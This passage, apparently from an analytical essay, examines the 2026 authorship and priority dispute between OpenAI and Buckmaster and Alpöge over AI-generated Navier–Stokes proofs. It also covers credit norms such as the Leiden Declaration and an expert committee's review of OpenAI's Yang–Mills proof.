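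Buckmaster's and Bubeck's accounts of the authorship dispute overlap more than the allegations suggest. Buckmaster says Bubeck proposed that either Buckmaster and Alpöge post their Euler result and OpenAI post its Navier–Stokes proof the next day, or Buckmaster alone write up the Navier–Stokes result and acknowledge the model. Buckmaster declined both. He says that when he warned he would go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says the two sides were brainstorming, and that when they discussed having Buckmaster rewrite OpenAI's proof, he remarked that it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He adds that Buckmaster and Alpöge had admitted using internal Anthropic models for their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster calls the collaboration purely personal, with neither employer officially involved. Both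 descriptions could be true, since an employee can use an employer's tools on a personal project.

Both sides agree that Alpöge's job was the obstacle to his being an author of the Navier–Stokes write-up, but they disagree about whether Bubeck also wanted him off his own work. OpenAI had good reason to keep its internal model away from a competitor's employee, which justified limiting Alpöge's access but not his credit. Authorship is supposed to record who did the work, and neither Alpöge nor Buckmaster had taken part in OpenAI's proof. If Buckmaster's work on the Euler equations entitled him to be an author, it entitled Alpöge too, because they had done that work together.

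### What a rumour is worth to a rival

A rumour that someone has solved a problem can make an expensive attempt worthwhile for others, even if the rumour contains no mathematics. Suppose a company would gain $40 million in publicity by solving a famous problem, and an attempt costs $5 million. If the company puts its chance of success at 5%, it expects to lose $3 million. A credible report that somebody has just solved the problem with similar AI might raise its estimate to 30%, for an expected gain of $7 million. Even if coming second halved the publicity, the company would still expect to gain $1 million.

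The rumour that OpenAI heard was inaccurate, because the pair had solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI had another reason to try, since its new model was doing unusually well on tests. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that after hearing the rumour "we were curious if ours could do it too". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compared this with computer security, where word that a flaw exists can now be enough to prompt someone to set AI agents looking for it.

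The pair lost the chance to be first with Navier–Stokes and the time to write their papers properly. Posting a hash on 22 August would not have prevented either loss. It would have proved when they had their Euler proof, but OpenAI accepts their priority on that result anyway.

Tao warned on social media that researchers may stop "sharing any promising research directions with the broader community". The two-stage race described earlier suggests that a much faster rival, such as a company with thousands of agents, would give researchers more reason to do this, but also more reason to publish finished steps sooner. Against a rival who would publish, a team gains by hiding a finished first step only if the credit for that step is less than the credit for the second step multiplied by the team's chance of winning the second step from a level start. For equal teams that chance is one half. Against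 a rival ten times as fast it is one in eleven, so the second step must be worth more than eleven times as much as the first. But a promising direction earns almost no credit until somebody finishes a step, so researchers have more reason to keep it to themselves.

### Haste and the write-ups

The pair published their proofs early because of the race. Buckmaster says they had wanted to spend weeks making the AI-generated arguments readable, and he apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports. Tao wrote that outside events had forced them to publish before they had digested and polished the work, although he thought the introduction to one paper was in good shape. He considers solving such problems a stand-in for the real goal of understanding.

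Hill and Stein found that structural biologists who raced to publish produced less accurate structures. Here the Lean versions kept haste from introducing errors, but haste still left the papers barely readable. That made them little help to the many mathematicians who read a proof to learn a technique they can use elsewhere. Readers did get the results several weeks sooner.

### A checkable proof from a private system

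Once mathematicians have confirmed that a Lean proof's formal statement means what they intended, the result stands even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model that found it. DeepMind earned credit for AlphaFold 2 in a similar way when it won the CASP contest before explaining its method, but biologists then needed the method to make their own predictions. Mathematicians who have a full proof can use its ideas straight away. Checkable proofs thus make it easier for a company to keep its system private, because it doesn't have to reveal the system to be believed.

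A Lean check cannot show where a proof's ideas came from. The mathematician Olga Holtz, whom Torres quotes, wrote that such a check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit". In the Navier–Stokes case, the evidence about credit is in prompts, training data and phone calls, most of which OpenAI controls.

On 10 September, in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society called the proof a milestone and joined in celebrating it, but raised concerns about open science and equal opportunity because the model was "not generally accessible". Few universities could afford to repeat the work even if they had the model. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, and OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million.

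The objection also applies to OpenAI's rivals. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a far-reaching statement connected with the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with an internal AI model and released it only as an enormous Lean file. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expected that mathematicians would need some time to digest the proof, but noted that they at least had a human author to ask.

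The pair's other results that day were easier to read. With Matei Coiculescu, they released a proof that the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI had said in September that its agents had also shown this. Alpöge and Buckmaster then proved the same for Navier–Stokes, which resolved the complaint about a loophole. They built an approximate solution numerically and proved that a true one lies close to it. Both proofs have Lean versions, though Tao thought the Navier–Stokes paper still needed proper writing. OpenAI therefore has priority for the problem as Clay wrote it, and Alpöge and Buckmaster have priority for the harder version that many experts cared about more.

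### Why OpenAI declined the prize

OpenAI said it would not claim the Millennium Prize and had released the result to report on the progress of its models. The Next Web took this as a sign that OpenAI doubted whether a proof with an outside force would meet Clay's criteria. Such doubt is unlikely to be the main reason, because statement C explicitly allows a smooth force. The $1 million would not have covered the computing cost, and Clay requires journal publication and a two-year wait, so the prize would have come after the model was out of date. OpenAI got immediate publicity by announcing the result itself, and the credit went to the system.

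A company that wants credit for its system has a reason to play down what people contributed. Buckmaster says OpenAI first told Alpöge that its staff had provided very little input, but that it emerged during the calls that a whole team had tried several approaches. OpenAI's published account gives more detail about how its staff chose the problems, moved agents around and combined their ideas. Yet the paper lists only "OPENAI" as its author. An anonymous Belgian researcher complained in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that this makes it impossible to separate the contributions of the staff, the agents and the people who devised the strategy.

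Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa devised much of that strategy. Martínez-Zoroa began developing it in his 2021 doctoral dissertation, which Córdoba supervised, when most specialists were relying on computer simulations. By 2023 the two had proved blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force, and they published their partial results as they went. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. OpenAI's paper cites their work, including some done with Fan Zheng. But in the main text of its announcement, OpenAI mentions a 1934 result by Jean Leray and congratulates Alpöge and Buckmaster without naming Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

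Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published each step of their work, which allowed two teams with far more computing power to finish first. Experts know what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa contributed, and Clay may recognise earlier published insights if it ever awards the prize, but the public mostly heard that an AI had solved the problem. Martínez-Zoroa said he was very happy for Buckmaster, though "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

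### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had tried to agree on rules for such cases three months before the dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) followed a conference at Leiden University and was published on 2 June. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and it has more than 2,600 signatories. It recommends that authors disclose the AI tools and computing power they used, and make an active effort to credit earlier ideas, because AI systems often fail to. Authors who cannot trace their sources properly should say so. The declaration also recommends that credit and responsibility stay with people, that results appear in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases and blog posts only as a supplement, and that companies get consent before training on mathematicians' work.

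OpenAI met some of these requests. It published a full paper and a Lean version, cited its predecessors, and gave the number of agents and the amount of text they produced. But it announced the result on its own website, listed no person as an author, and could not rule out having trained on Alpöge and Buckmaster's data. Alpöge and Buckmaster listed themselves as authors, disclosed their AI tools and credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa prominently. They too announced their results online before peer review, as they had planned, but they say outside pressure made them post the papers before they were ready.

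The declaration has little influence over companies because nobody can enforce its norms. A mathematician who breaks them risks the disapproval of the people who review her papers and consider her for jobs. OpenAI depends mainly on customers and investors, few of whom care how it cites its sources. But it also employs mathematicians who do care and needs outside experts to vouch for its results, so disapproval can still harm it.

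Some mathematicians want companies to stop altogether. In a September declaration that Torres describes, 25 Fields medallists called AI companies' focus on benchmarks "severely misaligned" with the goals of mathematics. After OpenAI released solutions to several other famous problems in October, the Association for Human Mathematics complained in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians had not asked for the work, and pointed out that an advisory group on AI had told companies not to test advanced problems on internal models. If companies obeyed, a rumour could no longer set off a race like September's, but mathematicians would wait longer for results that many want, including methods they can reuse.

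### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI handled its next big claim differently. It had a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. That is half of another Millennium problem. Before publishing, OpenAI took the proof to five experts led by the physicist David Gross. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they would check whether the formal statements matched the standard definitions before releasing the Lean proof.

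The committee found two faults that the proof checker Lean could not have caught. First, OpenAI's original theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Second, as Douglas and colleagues wrote in their statement of 25 November, the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited". Lean can accept a proof that cites nobody, so someone who knows the literature has to check the citations.

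The committee's decision to hold back OpenAI's material while it did this drew much criticism. Its members still thought a short, fixed delay was worthwhile, because readers would then receive a proof together with an explanation of what it does and does not establish. But they concluded that the people who apply such a policy should not also set it. Until physicists could discuss the question openly, they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed.

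Unlike a company's embargo, outsiders control this kind of delay and use the time to check the work and its attribution. Such a delay might have helped in September. An independent group could have recorded both teams' dates, given Alpöge and Buckmaster time to write, and examined the attribution before either side announced anything. Both teams would have had to trust the group to keep each team's proofs from the other, much as physicists in 1940 trusted journals to hold their fission papers.
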